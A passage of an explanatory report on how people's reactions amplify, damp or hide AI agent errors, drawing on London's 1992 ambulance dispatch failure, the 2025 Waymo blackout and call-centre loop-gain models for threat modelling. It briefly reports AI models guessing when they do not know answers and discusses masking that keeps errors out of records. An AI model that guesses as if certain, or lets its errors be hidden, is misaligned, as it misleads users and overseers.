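# How Human Reactions Amplify or Hide Small Errors by AI Agents

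## What a second-order human response is

A second-order human response is a change in people's behavior, caused by an AI agent's output or errors, that alters the size, spread or visibility of the error. These people may be customers, staff, traders or anyone else who acts on the agent's output. This report covers the harm that people add, remove or conceal after the agent makes a mistake.

Suppose three people at a grocery shop pack delivery orders and also answer the phone. On a busy evening they have sixty orders to pack in two hours, at six minutes an order, which fills their time exactly. An AI agent sends each customer a delivery time that is ten minutes too early. If every customer simply waited, the error would mildly annoy sixty people but wouldn't delay any orders. But twenty of them ring to ask where their order is. Each call takes three minutes, so the staff lose an hour of packing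 time between them, and the last order leaves the shop twenty minutes later. The customer at the end of the queue now waits thirty minutes past the time in the message, and may well ring too.

The ten minutes are the first-order error, the mistake in the agent's own output before anyone has reacted to it. The phone calls are a second-order human response, and so is the packers' choice to stop work on an order to answer them. Together they produce amplification, which means that the response makes the total error or harm larger than the first-order error alone. Here, the response delayed deliveries that the agent had only misdescribed. Safety analysts can treat the calls as repeat load, the extra demand from people who ask again because their first request was handled late or badly.

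People can also damp an error, which means making it smaller through a response such as a correction or a refusal. For example, a packer who spots the pattern early and texts everyone a later time is damping the error.

Masking, which is harder to judge, is a response that keeps an error out of the records or out of sight, whether or not it also limits the harm. Suppose the packers quietly start work ten minutes before their shift so that the orders go out when the agent's messages say they will. This is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the job done that departs from what the system expects or records. The customers are happy, and the logs show no mistakes by the agent. A driver who taps "delivered" while still two streets away hides the same error without reducing the harm. In both cases the owner sees a clean record and has good reason to give the agent more work. But on the first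 evening that the packers start at their usual time, the orders will go out ten minutes late again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example that a language model on its own can describe investment strategies, whereas an agent can carry out the trades. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, also looks for the ability to pursue a broad objective, such as making money, by breaking it into smaller goals. Because agents act, people often discover an error only after the agent has acted. In the shop, for example, the sixty messages have gone out before anyone has read one.

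Leading models still make errors. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how often they guess when they do not know the answer. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly in November 2026. The same measure was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of them.

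Recalling facts is a different task from running deliveries. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary office tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. Neither test measures how often a particular shop's agent makes errors, so the shop would have to measure that itself. But the guessing figure is relevant to how people react, because a guess looks to the customer like any other answer. A missing delivery time would also prompt phone calls, but everyone could see that it was missing.

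### Problems that look similar

Much recent research on how AI errors grow concerns agents that pass work to one another with no person involved. One agent writes an answer, a second revises it, and a third revises it again. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 such chains across ten fields of knowledge and scored the responses from 0 to 1 for unsupported or incorrect claims. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed a little correct material along with the doubtful claims.

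*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six mainstream frameworks for building teams of agents and found that a whole team could come to accept a minor inaccuracy when agents kept citing and reusing each other's messages over several rounds. Larger models may make this worse. In *Position* (2026), a paper on groups of interacting agents, large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. The paper's explanation is that more capable models write more persuasive rationales, and the agents that read them defer.

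These results need not conflict. Whether errors grow or shrink probably depends on how the agents are arranged, and a short line of agents that each refine an answer differs from a team that keeps quoting itself. The difference hardly matters for the grocery shop, where the first-order error is whatever error remains at the end of the chain, before customers react to it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses "error amplification factor" for two different measures. One is the error rate of a team of agents relative to that of a single agent. The other, with values of about 4 to 17, is the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. It would be a mistake to use that second range in a threat model as the effect of human reactions, because it measures neither human reactions nor the number of errors.

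Second-order responses also differ from deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use, such as cyberattacks and manipulation, from malfunctions, and both from systemic risks, which it defines as risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. In the grocery shop, the customer who rings about a late dinner and the packer who answers are both behaving sensibly and mean no harm. Most remedies for misuse don't apply, because there is no attacker to detect or lock out. Second-order responses also don't fit neatly into one of the report's categories, since they start from a malfunction and can become a systemic risk if enough people depend on the same agent. They may sometimes go unexamined for that reason.

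A reviewer can also miss an error. The same report uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny. A packer might read each delivery time before it goes out, find a wrong one plausible and let it through. The ten-minute error then reaches the customer unchanged, and nobody has changed what they do. But if the packer stops reading the times after a month of correct ones, that is a second-order response, because the agent's output has changed the packer's behaviour and weakened the check on every later error. An experiment that shows a reviewer one wrong answer on one afternoon can measure the miss, but not the slow change of habit.

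### How a reaction feeds back

A feedback loop exists when the result of a process becomes one of its causes. In the shop, late orders lead to calls, answering them takes time away from packing, and less packing makes more orders late.

Such a loop can fade or grow. Suppose the first twenty calls take up an hour. If the resulting delay brings ten more calls, and the delay from those brings five, the problem halves each round and fades before closing. If the first delay brings thirty calls instead, each round is worse than the last, until the customers give up or the shop takes the phone off the hook. The outcome depends on the loop gain, which is the amount of new error that one unit of error produces after one round of reaction. The same calls can also create a dampening loop, because a caller who cancels leaves one fewer order to pack. Real workplaces probably have both kinds of loop at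 once, so a threat model that lists only the amplifying one will tend to overstate the danger.

Accurate records do not prevent this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts a 2018 analysis by Ensign and colleagues of predictive policing software, which predates today's AI agents. Extra patrols in an area lead police to observe more crime there, and a model updated with those observations can send still more patrols to the same streets. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop could run away even if the observed crime correctly reflected the underlying rate wherever police were present, because the distortion came from where the police had looked.

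Delay makes a loop harder to stop. If the shop's owner reads the complaints the next morning, an evening of calls has already happened. Delay also makes overcorrection more likely. An owner who hears that people waited thirty minutes past their quoted time may add thirty minutes to every message, even though the agent was only wrong by ten. The next evening, the quoted times are twenty minutes too late, some customers order elsewhere, and the owner doesn't learn of the new problem until a day after it began.

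A clerk who estimated each delivery by hand would also make mistakes, but some times would be too early and others too late, and the calls would come in gradually. The agent gives all sixty customers the same ten-minute error, so they make the same complaint at about the same time. The size of this effect depends on the exposure share, which is the fraction of a population or market that acts on the agent's output. If only six of the sixty customers had received the agent's times, the packers would hardly have noticed.

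The example also depends on the packers having no time to spare. If a fourth person were free to take calls, the loop would break. Twenty customers would still ring, but packing would continue and the error would stay at ten minutes. The agent might therefore seem harmless in a test on a quiet Tuesday, yet the same error could delay the shop by an hour on Friday. The delay grows quite abruptly at about the point where the staff run out of spare time.

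### What threat models tend to leave out

A threat model is a structured account of the steps by which a system could cause harm, how likely each step is, and what would stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes threat modelling as a way to identify vulnerabilities and lists it among current practices for managing AI risk, along with testing what models can do and reporting incidents.

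Many threat models hold human behaviour fixed. For the grocery shop, such a model would list a wrong delivery time roughly as "customer waits ten minutes longer than expected, low severity". That entry is correct but omits the lost hour. The model may also include staff as a safeguard, with a note that they will spot and correct bad times. This assumes that staff will be as attentive in the fortieth week as in the first.

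There are understandable reasons for this. A developer can run an agent thousands of times on last month's orders, but the customers who placed those orders won't call in response to the agent's new messages. Responsibility is often split as well, because the company that builds the agent does not answer the shop's phone. People are also harder to test than software. Some older methods of hazard analysis do cover human actions, but an AI developer may never have used them.

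Großmann describes a similar habit in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Großmann argues that researchers typically frame alignment as a property of an individual system, while the harm may emerge from feedback between systems, people and institutions. Großmann also makes the much stronger claim that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI systems, although developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A threat modeller can accept the point about feedback without accepting this stronger claim. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a rival view, that AI is a normal technology whose effects reach the world through people and institutions. Großmann agrees that the effects arrive this way, but replies that institutions adapt to new capabilities and incentives,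 which can create new risks. In this report's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor's point leaves room for damping and Großmann's reply for amplification. Which effect is stronger depends on the particular workplace and can't be settled by general argument.

To put people back into a threat model, an analyst first lists everyone who reacts, since nobody can estimate a reaction they have not thought of. Dispatch systems, which send vehicles and crews to calls, are a good place to practise. The analyst then makes a rough estimate of how much each reaction multiplies the error. It is harder to predict how users and reviewers will respond to mistakes, and how workers will adapt when an algorithm sets their targets. The analyst also has to search separately for errors that people quietly repair, because these will not appear in the records. In markets, traders may all react at once, and any system that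 learns from data, such as a recommender system, may be learning from reactions it caused. The analyst can then write the reactions into the threat model, test for amplification and set limits, for instance with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows a system when a measured quantity passes a limit. Finally, the analyst has to decide how far to rely on the evidence, given that several of the main cases happened before there were AI agents.

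## Listing everyone who reacts to a dispatch system

Many people depend on a dispatch system's decisions without seeing the software, so a list of its users leaves out many of those who will react when it makes a mistake.

A better list starts from the system's outputs. The analyst writes down each kind of message or action the system produces, including delays and silences, because people who hear nothing also react. For each output, the analyst looks for four groups of people. Recipients get the output directly and act on it. Other people wait for those recipients, as a patient waits for an ambulance crew. Bystanders didn't ask for the service, but it gets in their way. Helpers step in when something goes wrong, whether or not that is their job. One person can belong to two groups.

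For each group, the analyst notes what people see, what they want, how fast they act and what capacity they use up. People react to what they see, which is often not the error itself. For example, a caller sees an empty street, not a wrong position on a map. What people want suggests whether they will make the error larger or smaller, and their speed determines whether they react before anyone has corrected it. Capacity means any limited resource that a reaction uses, such as staff time, phone lines or road space.

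The notes on capacity are the best guide to loops. Once the list is complete, the analyst searches these notes for any capacity that one group uses up and another needs. In the grocery shop, that was the packers' time, which both orders and phone calls took up.

### London Ambulance Service, October 1992

The main case predates AI agents by three decades. The software followed fixed rules and learned nothing, and a modern agent might cope better with patchy data. But the software sent ambulances with little human checking, and crews and callers should react to an AI agent in much the same way, because they reacted to where the ambulances went rather than how the software had chosen them.

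In 1992 the London Ambulance Service was the largest in the world and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written after the dispatch system broke down, describes how staff had previously worked on paper. A call taker filled in a form, and a conveyor belt carried it across the control room. An allocator then picked a vehicle, using notes and radio reports, and a colleague telephoned the station or radioed the crew. Crews and stations often had a say in which vehicle went.

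The new system was meant to do most of this automatically. Equipment in each vehicle transmitted the vehicle's location, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report their status at each stage of a job. The software then proposed the nearest available vehicle. If that vehicle could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and dispatch the vehicle.

The service introduced the system in stages during 1992, and for months staff corrected it by hand. They took calls on the computer but kept paper copies. An allocator for each of London's three divisions worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, and together they could update a vehicle's status or override a bad proposal. They had to correct for radio signals that failed in some places, channels that became overloaded at shift changes, and, until October, a formula error that made the software miss every 53rd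 vehicle in the fleet.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers switched to full automation. They took away the paper backup, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators and ran London as a single area. Staff could use only the vehicles the computer proposed. The inquiry team found that the software worked the same way before and during the breakdown, so the sudden collapse most likely happened because the service had removed what was damping the errors. But managers changed so much that morning that nobody can say how much each change contributed.

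### How the errors grew in London

The system coped while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, it had the wrong location or status for more vehicles, and allocators in their new positions were less able to spot the mistakes. The software sent several ambulances to one incident, or failed to send the closest ambulance. These bad allocations were the first-order error. The wrong locations were faulty input, and would have done no harm if someone had caught them before a vehicle left.

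Crews reacted first. They arrived late, sometimes after a needlessly long drive, and met an angry public. The inquiry team thought frustration may have led more of them to press the status buttons in the wrong order or to take a different vehicle than the one allocated. Sometimes another crew went instead. Each of these responses made the records less accurate, which made the next allocation worse.

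The crews also had older grievances. The system sent them further and further from their home stations, so they worked in unfamiliar areas and had a longer trip back at the end of a shift. It also took away the station's choice of vehicle, which turned a normal local practice into a workaround. Managers had expected the software to end such habits, which the inquiry team called a misguided or naive belief.

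Radio traffic created a second loop. In the month before the switch, frustrated crews made more voice calls, which crowded the channels. More of the computer's messages to vehicles then failed, so crews used the radio even more. On 26 October, an instruction to keep voice traffic to a minimum let more of the computer's messages through. But without voice contact, nobody corrected the wrong or duplicate allocations, which cancelled the benefit. The radio calls had been both amplifying the problem and damping it, and an analyst who had listed crews only as a source of congestion would have approved the instruction.

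Meanwhile, people who had called for an ambulance rang back to ask where it was. Average ring times peaked at around 10 minutes on 26 October, and each delay in answering held up other patients. Managers blamed unusually high demand, but the service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its daily average for October. When the inquiry team adjusted the number of calls to include only the usual number of repeats per incident, the total was only 6% above average. Most of the extra calls were ring-backs and duplicates that staff had not recognised as such.

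Even with the ring-backs, total calls stayed within the range that the service could expect on 95 days out of 100. An alarm for abnormal call volume might therefore not have gone off while callers waited ten minutes for an answer. The normal total also suggests that the repeat calls did so much damage because the control room had too few call takers and a slow computer. To estimate loop gain from ring-backs, an analyst needs to know both the number of repeat calls and how much time staff had to spare.

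Control room staff added to the delays while trying to help. When an allocator selected a vehicle, nobody else could allocate it, so the ambulance was unavailable while the allocator tried to reach its crew. Allocators also lost time trying to stop incident summaries from scrolling out of view. At one point someone cleared the queue of error reports to speed up the computer. The inquiry team thought this probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance assigned. In this report's terms, clearing the queue was a masking response because it removed the warnings without fixing the problems.

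Some of the loops were in the software. The system produced an exception message when something didn't match, such as when a crew responded in the wrong vehicle. Messages that staff hadn't dealt with generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the computer. The software also put calls back on the waiting list after a crew had attended them if the status reports were incomplete. As free vehicles became scarcer and more distant, the software took longer to work out which one to propose.

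To tell the two kinds of loop apart, the analyst can ask whether the problem would still grow if everyone kept behaving exactly as they did before the error. The exception messages would still have multiplied, so that loop was in the software, and a programmer could have found it by feeding the system bad data. The ring-backs would have stopped, so no test of the software alone could have revealed them. In practice the two kinds of loop reinforced each other, since a crew that took the wrong vehicle also created an exception message.

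### Two corrections, and the advice that followed

The inquiry team found no direct evidence that crews deliberately misused the system, although managers constantly blamed the problems on this. It did find circumstantial evidence that some crews had tried to confuse the system by failing to report their status properly, and thought that a small amount of this had probably occurred. But it judged the effect to be no greater than that of failed radio transmissions. Crews also missed buttons because an incident was urgent, or because they had grown tired of resending messages. The cause affects the remedy, because discipline that might deter deliberate misuse won't help a crew whose terminal keeps failing.

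Claims about deaths also need correcting. Publicity at the time suggested that the breakdown may have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union stated that patients had died as a direct result. By the time of the inquiry, coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and none had concluded that the service could be blamed for a death. This does not show that the delays were harmless, and the inquiry team acknowledged the distress they caused and the service's repeated failure to respond as quickly as it should. The case can be used in a threat model as evidence of severe delay, but not of a known number of deaths.

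On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to its semi-manual method, which ran with reasonable success for about a week. It had also put more call takers on each shift, so we can't credit the recovery to hand correction alone. Then, shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system locked up. A programmer had left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory each time a vehicle went out. Staff switched to paper, with little disruption because the hour was quiet. The computer had done far more damage on 26 October, when it kept running throughout.

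The inquiry team advised the service to introduce any new system in steps, starting each one only when staff had confidence in the previous one. The first step would cover call taking and finding addresses, with printed details for human allocators. Next, the service would give allocators reliable information about each vehicle's location and status. It would then try out the computer's proposals, at first only as suggestions. Call takers would send ambulances themselves only after everyone fully trusted the proposals, and then only within limits, such as when a vehicle was within 10 minutes of the incident. The whole programme might take four years.

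This order lets people keep correcting errors until the data is good enough for the system to run without their help. But adding a system in steps is not enough by itself. The service had already spent most of 1992 adding the system piece by piece, but developers kept changing it, so it was never stable enough for a full test. The last step then removed nearly every check at once. Good results from a phase when people correct errors by hand are also weak evidence about the software unless someone counts the corrections.

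### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, a car also sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

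One such request takes a few moments. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, the assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The first-order error was that a car was too cautious and stood still at a junction it could have crossed. Hundreds of cars faced the same situation that evening, so they all drew on the same group of assistants.

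Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts the size of that group at about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the number was similar in December, there was at most one assistant for every twelve cars in the blackout area, even if every assistant worldwide had handled only those cars. Outsiders can't work out how close the assistants were to their limit. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a senator's inquiry disclosed how often their assistants step in.

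The backlog required only more requests than people could answer, not a change in human behaviour. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. Both would be feedback loops within the technology, like the exception messages in London.

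People then reacted to the stationary cars. The Business Journal (2025) reported that other drivers had to swerve around cars stopped in the middle of junctions. One rider interviewed by Transport Topics (2025) stayed in the car for a couple of minutes to see what would happen, then spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support. Residents rang the city, and 911 dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders, where they often had to wait on hold.

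The best record of this is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the commission for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, about half of one dispatcher's time over those five hours, and one of them lasted 53 minutes. The centre had little time to spare, because 911 received 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785. The large majority of those 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The cars added to dispatchers' work mainly through the calls dispatchers had to make to the hotline.

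The fire department's records contain three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a car to make room for other crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. A car blocked an additional crew heading to another fire, and a dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), city officials told a March hearing that such incidents turn first responders into "default roadside assistance".

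After Waymo suspended the service and stopped taking passengers, cars that were already stuck stayed where they were until an assistant answered or someone came to fetch them. The city received most reports of problem cars after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m.

### Reading the Waymo figures

Waymo disclosed that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages, defined as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it. Waymo cautioned that ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, and that only an expert review could show whether a car had really needed help.

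Some accounts count stoppages as vehicles. KQED wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. There were at most 829 cars, which stopped nearly twice each on average. A car that stops twice makes twice the work for its helpers, so a threat model that counts only cars will underestimate the load.

The 96% figure covers only how the stoppages ended, so a car that drove off after half an hour would count as a success. The city asked for the durations and locations but couldn't get them, because Waymo treats its detailed reports as confidential. The remaining 4% comes to about 64 stoppages. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. City records contain at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

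Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, since many of the stoppages may have happened elsewhere. But the figure suggests that the driving software usually handled a dark junction well. A test of one car at one junction would probably have gone fine, and would not have shown how many requests would reach the assistants at once.

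It is unclear how much of the evening's trouble the cars caused, and SFMTA stated that their effects are difficult to separate from those of the power cut. It counted 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday, but believed that the real number was much higher because staff had put their work ahead of paperwork. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had told the commission in January that the company's cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Both parties had something at stake, since the city wanted stricter rules and Waymo argued that the event called for none. The fire department's times are probably the most reliable evidence, because staff logged them while doing their jobs.

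No regulator seems to have settled the question since. California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September in the same proceeding, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, and leaves the proceeding open. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the department adopted in April, which include a time limit for answering first responders but don't apportion blame for December. The department later barred Waymo from freeways, but that followed incidents in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

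Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can step in sooner, and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It also gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by priority, according to SFCTA. At the March hearing, its representatives could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

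The blackout marker reduces the load at its source, which is probably the most effective place, but it only works for blackouts. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor wrote to the state afterwards, citing reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. In November, several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Many of the same people had to deal with the stopped cars each time, even though the causes were different.

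### The completed lists

Neither the London inquiry team nor San Francisco timed most of these reactions, so several of the speeds listed are estimates. What people wanted is also partly inferred.

**London Ambulance Service, 26 and 27 October 1992**

| Who reacts | What they see | What they want | How fast they act | Capacity they use up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews and stations (recipients) | A distant job, or one with another ambulance already there | To reach patients, and to keep local choice | Within minutes; habits form over weeks | Vehicles, radio channels, accurate records |
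| Call takers and allocators (recipients) | Proposed vehicles and fast-scrolling lists | To cover every incident | Seconds to minutes | Their own time, and vehicles held on screen |
| Patients and callers (waiting on crews) | No ambulance | To know when it will come | Minutes | Phone lines and call takers |
| People at the scene (bystanders) | A crew arriving late | Help, and an explanation | At once | The crew's time and goodwill |
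| Staff who fix exception messages (helpers) | A growing queue | To clear it | Minutes, then longer | Staff time |

**Waymo, 20 December 2025**

| Who reacts | What they see | What they want | How fast they act | Capacity they use up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants (recipients and helpers) | A queue of requests | To give a safe answer | Usually promptly; slower after 5 p.m. | Their own time |
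| Riders (waiting on assistants) | A car that won't move | To continue or get out | A few minutes | Customer support |
| Other drivers and bus operators (bystanders) | A blocked lane | To get past | Seconds for cars; one bus lost 41 minutes | Road space and bus service |
| Residents who ring the city (bystanders) | A car blocking the street | Someone to move it | Minutes | City and 911 phone lines |
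| Ambulance and fire crews (bystanders, then helpers) | A car in the way | To reach the emergency | Minutes | Emergency crews' time |
| 911 dispatchers (helpers) | Reports from blocked crews | To reach Waymo | 11 to 14 minutes after sending the crew, in two cases | Dispatchers' time and the hotline |
| Waymo's retrieval crews (helpers) | Stranded cars across the city | To collect them | Unknown | Tow trucks and staff |

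In London, a list of direct users would have included the control room staff and the crews but not the callers, so it would have missed the feedback loop that tied up the phones. For Waymo, the list would have included the riders, who mostly just sat in a parked car for a few minutes, but not the bus passengers, the firefighters or the patient waiting for the ambulance.

It would also have omitted the dispatchers, despite an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, they called the same hotline five times during another emergency activation and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

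## Estimating how much a reaction multiplies an error

After identifying who reacts, an analyst estimates how much each reaction adds to the error. A rough estimate needs only one number, the loop gain g, which is the amount of new error that each unit of error produces in the next round.

In the grocery shop, twenty phone calls led to ten more and then five, so g was 0.5. The total, 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, is 40 calls, twice as many as the agent's mistake caused directly.

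### The formula

Many errors last longer than one evening. Suppose an agent adds the same disturbance, u, in every round, such as a ten-minute mistake in every delivery time. The total error in the next round is then u plus g times the total error in this one. If g is between 0 and 1, the total rises by less each time and settles at a level x where x = u + gx. Rearranging gives:

x = u/(1 − g)

The total is twice the original disturbance when g is 0.5, five times when g is 0.8, and ten times when g is 0.9. A small mistake in estimating g therefore changes the estimated total much more when g is close to 1 than when it is low.

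If g is above 1, the error keeps growing. At g = 1.2, a ten-minute disturbance grows to a total of 22 minutes by the second round and about 260 minutes by the tenth. The formula would give a meaningless minus 50 minutes, so an analyst using a spreadsheet should first check that g is below 1.

A negative g means the reaction counteracts the error. At g = −0.5, the 10-minute error falls to 5, rises to 7.5, and settles at about 6.7. When g is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The shop owner who added 30 minutes to every message because of a 10-minute error had a g of −3, which left the times 20 minutes too late. If the owner had reacted in the same proportion the next evening, the times would have been 70 minutes too early.

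When people react in several ways at once, the analyst can add the gains if they are in the same unit. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) does this for warming, adding separate feedback factors and putting the sum into the same formula. As with a single gain, the result is meaningful only if the sum is below 1. In the shop, ring-backs alone, with a gain of 0.6, would multiply the error by 2.5. If cancelled orders had a gain of −0.3, the combined gain would be 0.3 and the multiplier about 1.4.

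### A phone line with repeat calls

Suppose 100 people an hour call a support line with a new problem, and the staff can answer 120 calls an hour. If each call leads to r repeat calls on average, then r is the loop gain and the total load is 100/(1 − r) calls an hour.

| Repeat calls per call (r) | Total calls an hour | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 111 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 118 | 2 |
| 0.167 | 120 | 0 |
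| 0.20 | 125 | −5 |
| 0.30 | 143 | −23 |

The tipping point is r = 0.167, where the total load equals capacity. If an AI agent's answers get slightly worse and r rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the line gets only 14 more calls an hour but can no longer keep up, even though the loop gain is still far below 1. An analyst therefore has to compare both the total load with capacity and g with 1. On a busier day with 110 new calls an hour, the tipping point would be only 0.083.

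At first, with 125 calls an hour, the queue grows by only five calls an hour, so after four hours twenty people are waiting and the last of them will wait ten minutes. But r is unlikely to stay at 0.20, because people who wait longer are more likely to hang up and try again. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), which tests how well AI models forecast changes at simulated bank call centres, cites a year of records from a real bank in which the share of callers who gave up rose roughly linearly with the average wait. If r reaches 0.30, the queue grows by 23 calls an hour.

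Because r depends on the wait, the repeat rate in the logs understates the loop gain. Suppose r is 0.10 at a load of 111 calls an hour, and every ten extra calls an hour raise it by 0.02. One extra call then leads to 0.10 repeat calls from the same person. It also makes the other 111 callers wait slightly longer, which leads to about 0.22 more repeat calls. The gain for a small extra error is therefore about 0.32, about three times the logged rate.

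Long waits can also keep the queue growing after the agent is fixed. If r is 0.10 when waits are short and 0.25 when they are long, 100 new calls an hour produce a load of 111 calls in the first case and 133 in the second. An agent's error that lasts an hour might lengthen waits enough to raise r to 0.25. The queue would then start to shrink only when new calls fell below 90 an hour.

### Callers who give up

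Planners often size call centres with a model called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers hang up when they run out of patience and never ring back. Under these assumptions, hanging up reduces the load. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites an example of a heavily loaded call centre where the average time to answer falls from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 when 3.1% of callers give up.

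Retrial queues are models in which people who don't get through try again later. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) distinguishes redials, by people who never got through, from reconnects, by people who did but had to call again. According to the paper, ignoring them can lead to either too many staff or too few. A manager who treats every logged call as new may hire too many, since some of the calls will disappear when waits get shorter. A manager who assumes that people who hang up won't call back will probably hire too few. The distinction is useful for AI agents too, because a slow agent mostly causes redials and a wrong one mostly causes reconnects, which extra staff won't prevent.

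The best recent evidence comes from Missouri, where people applying for food benefits have to complete an interview, usually by phone. No AI agent was involved, but the callers had nowhere else to go, and one of them rang ten times in three days. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) fits a queueing model to four call centres' records, which became public in a court case. At one centre, where the average wait was 39 minutes, about 2,930 calls arrived each day, but the estimated number of new callers was only 623. That ratio of 4.7 would mean a g of 0.79, and the ratio of 3.4 at another congested centre would mean a g of 0.71.

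These figures don't measure the gain from impatient callers alone, because the totals also include people who ring months later to renew their benefits and people who have to call back after sending in more documents. Impatience can hardly explain the ratio of 4.3 at a centre where the average wait was under two minutes.

Because the records didn't identify repeat callers, Daw and colleagues tried a range of plausible values for how many people give up for good, ring back within hours or ring back days later. They then chose the number of new calls that best reproduced the waits across that range. At the centre with 39-minute waits, the model's average wait was typically within about 3 minutes of the real one, but its average time to answer was off by 27 minutes.

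They also compared their staffing estimates with those from Erlang-A, which fell short by as much as 85%. That figure comes from a centre where Erlang-A failed to reproduce the waits at all, so it probably reflects the bad fit as much as repeat calls. By their model, the two congested centres would need 174 and 195 staff to keep the share of callers who give up below 10%, compared with 107 and 177 by Erlang-A.

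### Delay and the beer game

So far, each round of reaction has ended before the next one starts, but people often react a second time before their first reaction has had any effect. The classic evidence is the beer game, a classroom exercise from MIT that is decades older than AI agents. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal version 1989) analysed how people play it.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the stage below them and order more from the stage above, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers order, and the players may not talk to each other. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers order four cases a week until week 5, when their orders rise to eight and stay there for the rest of the game.

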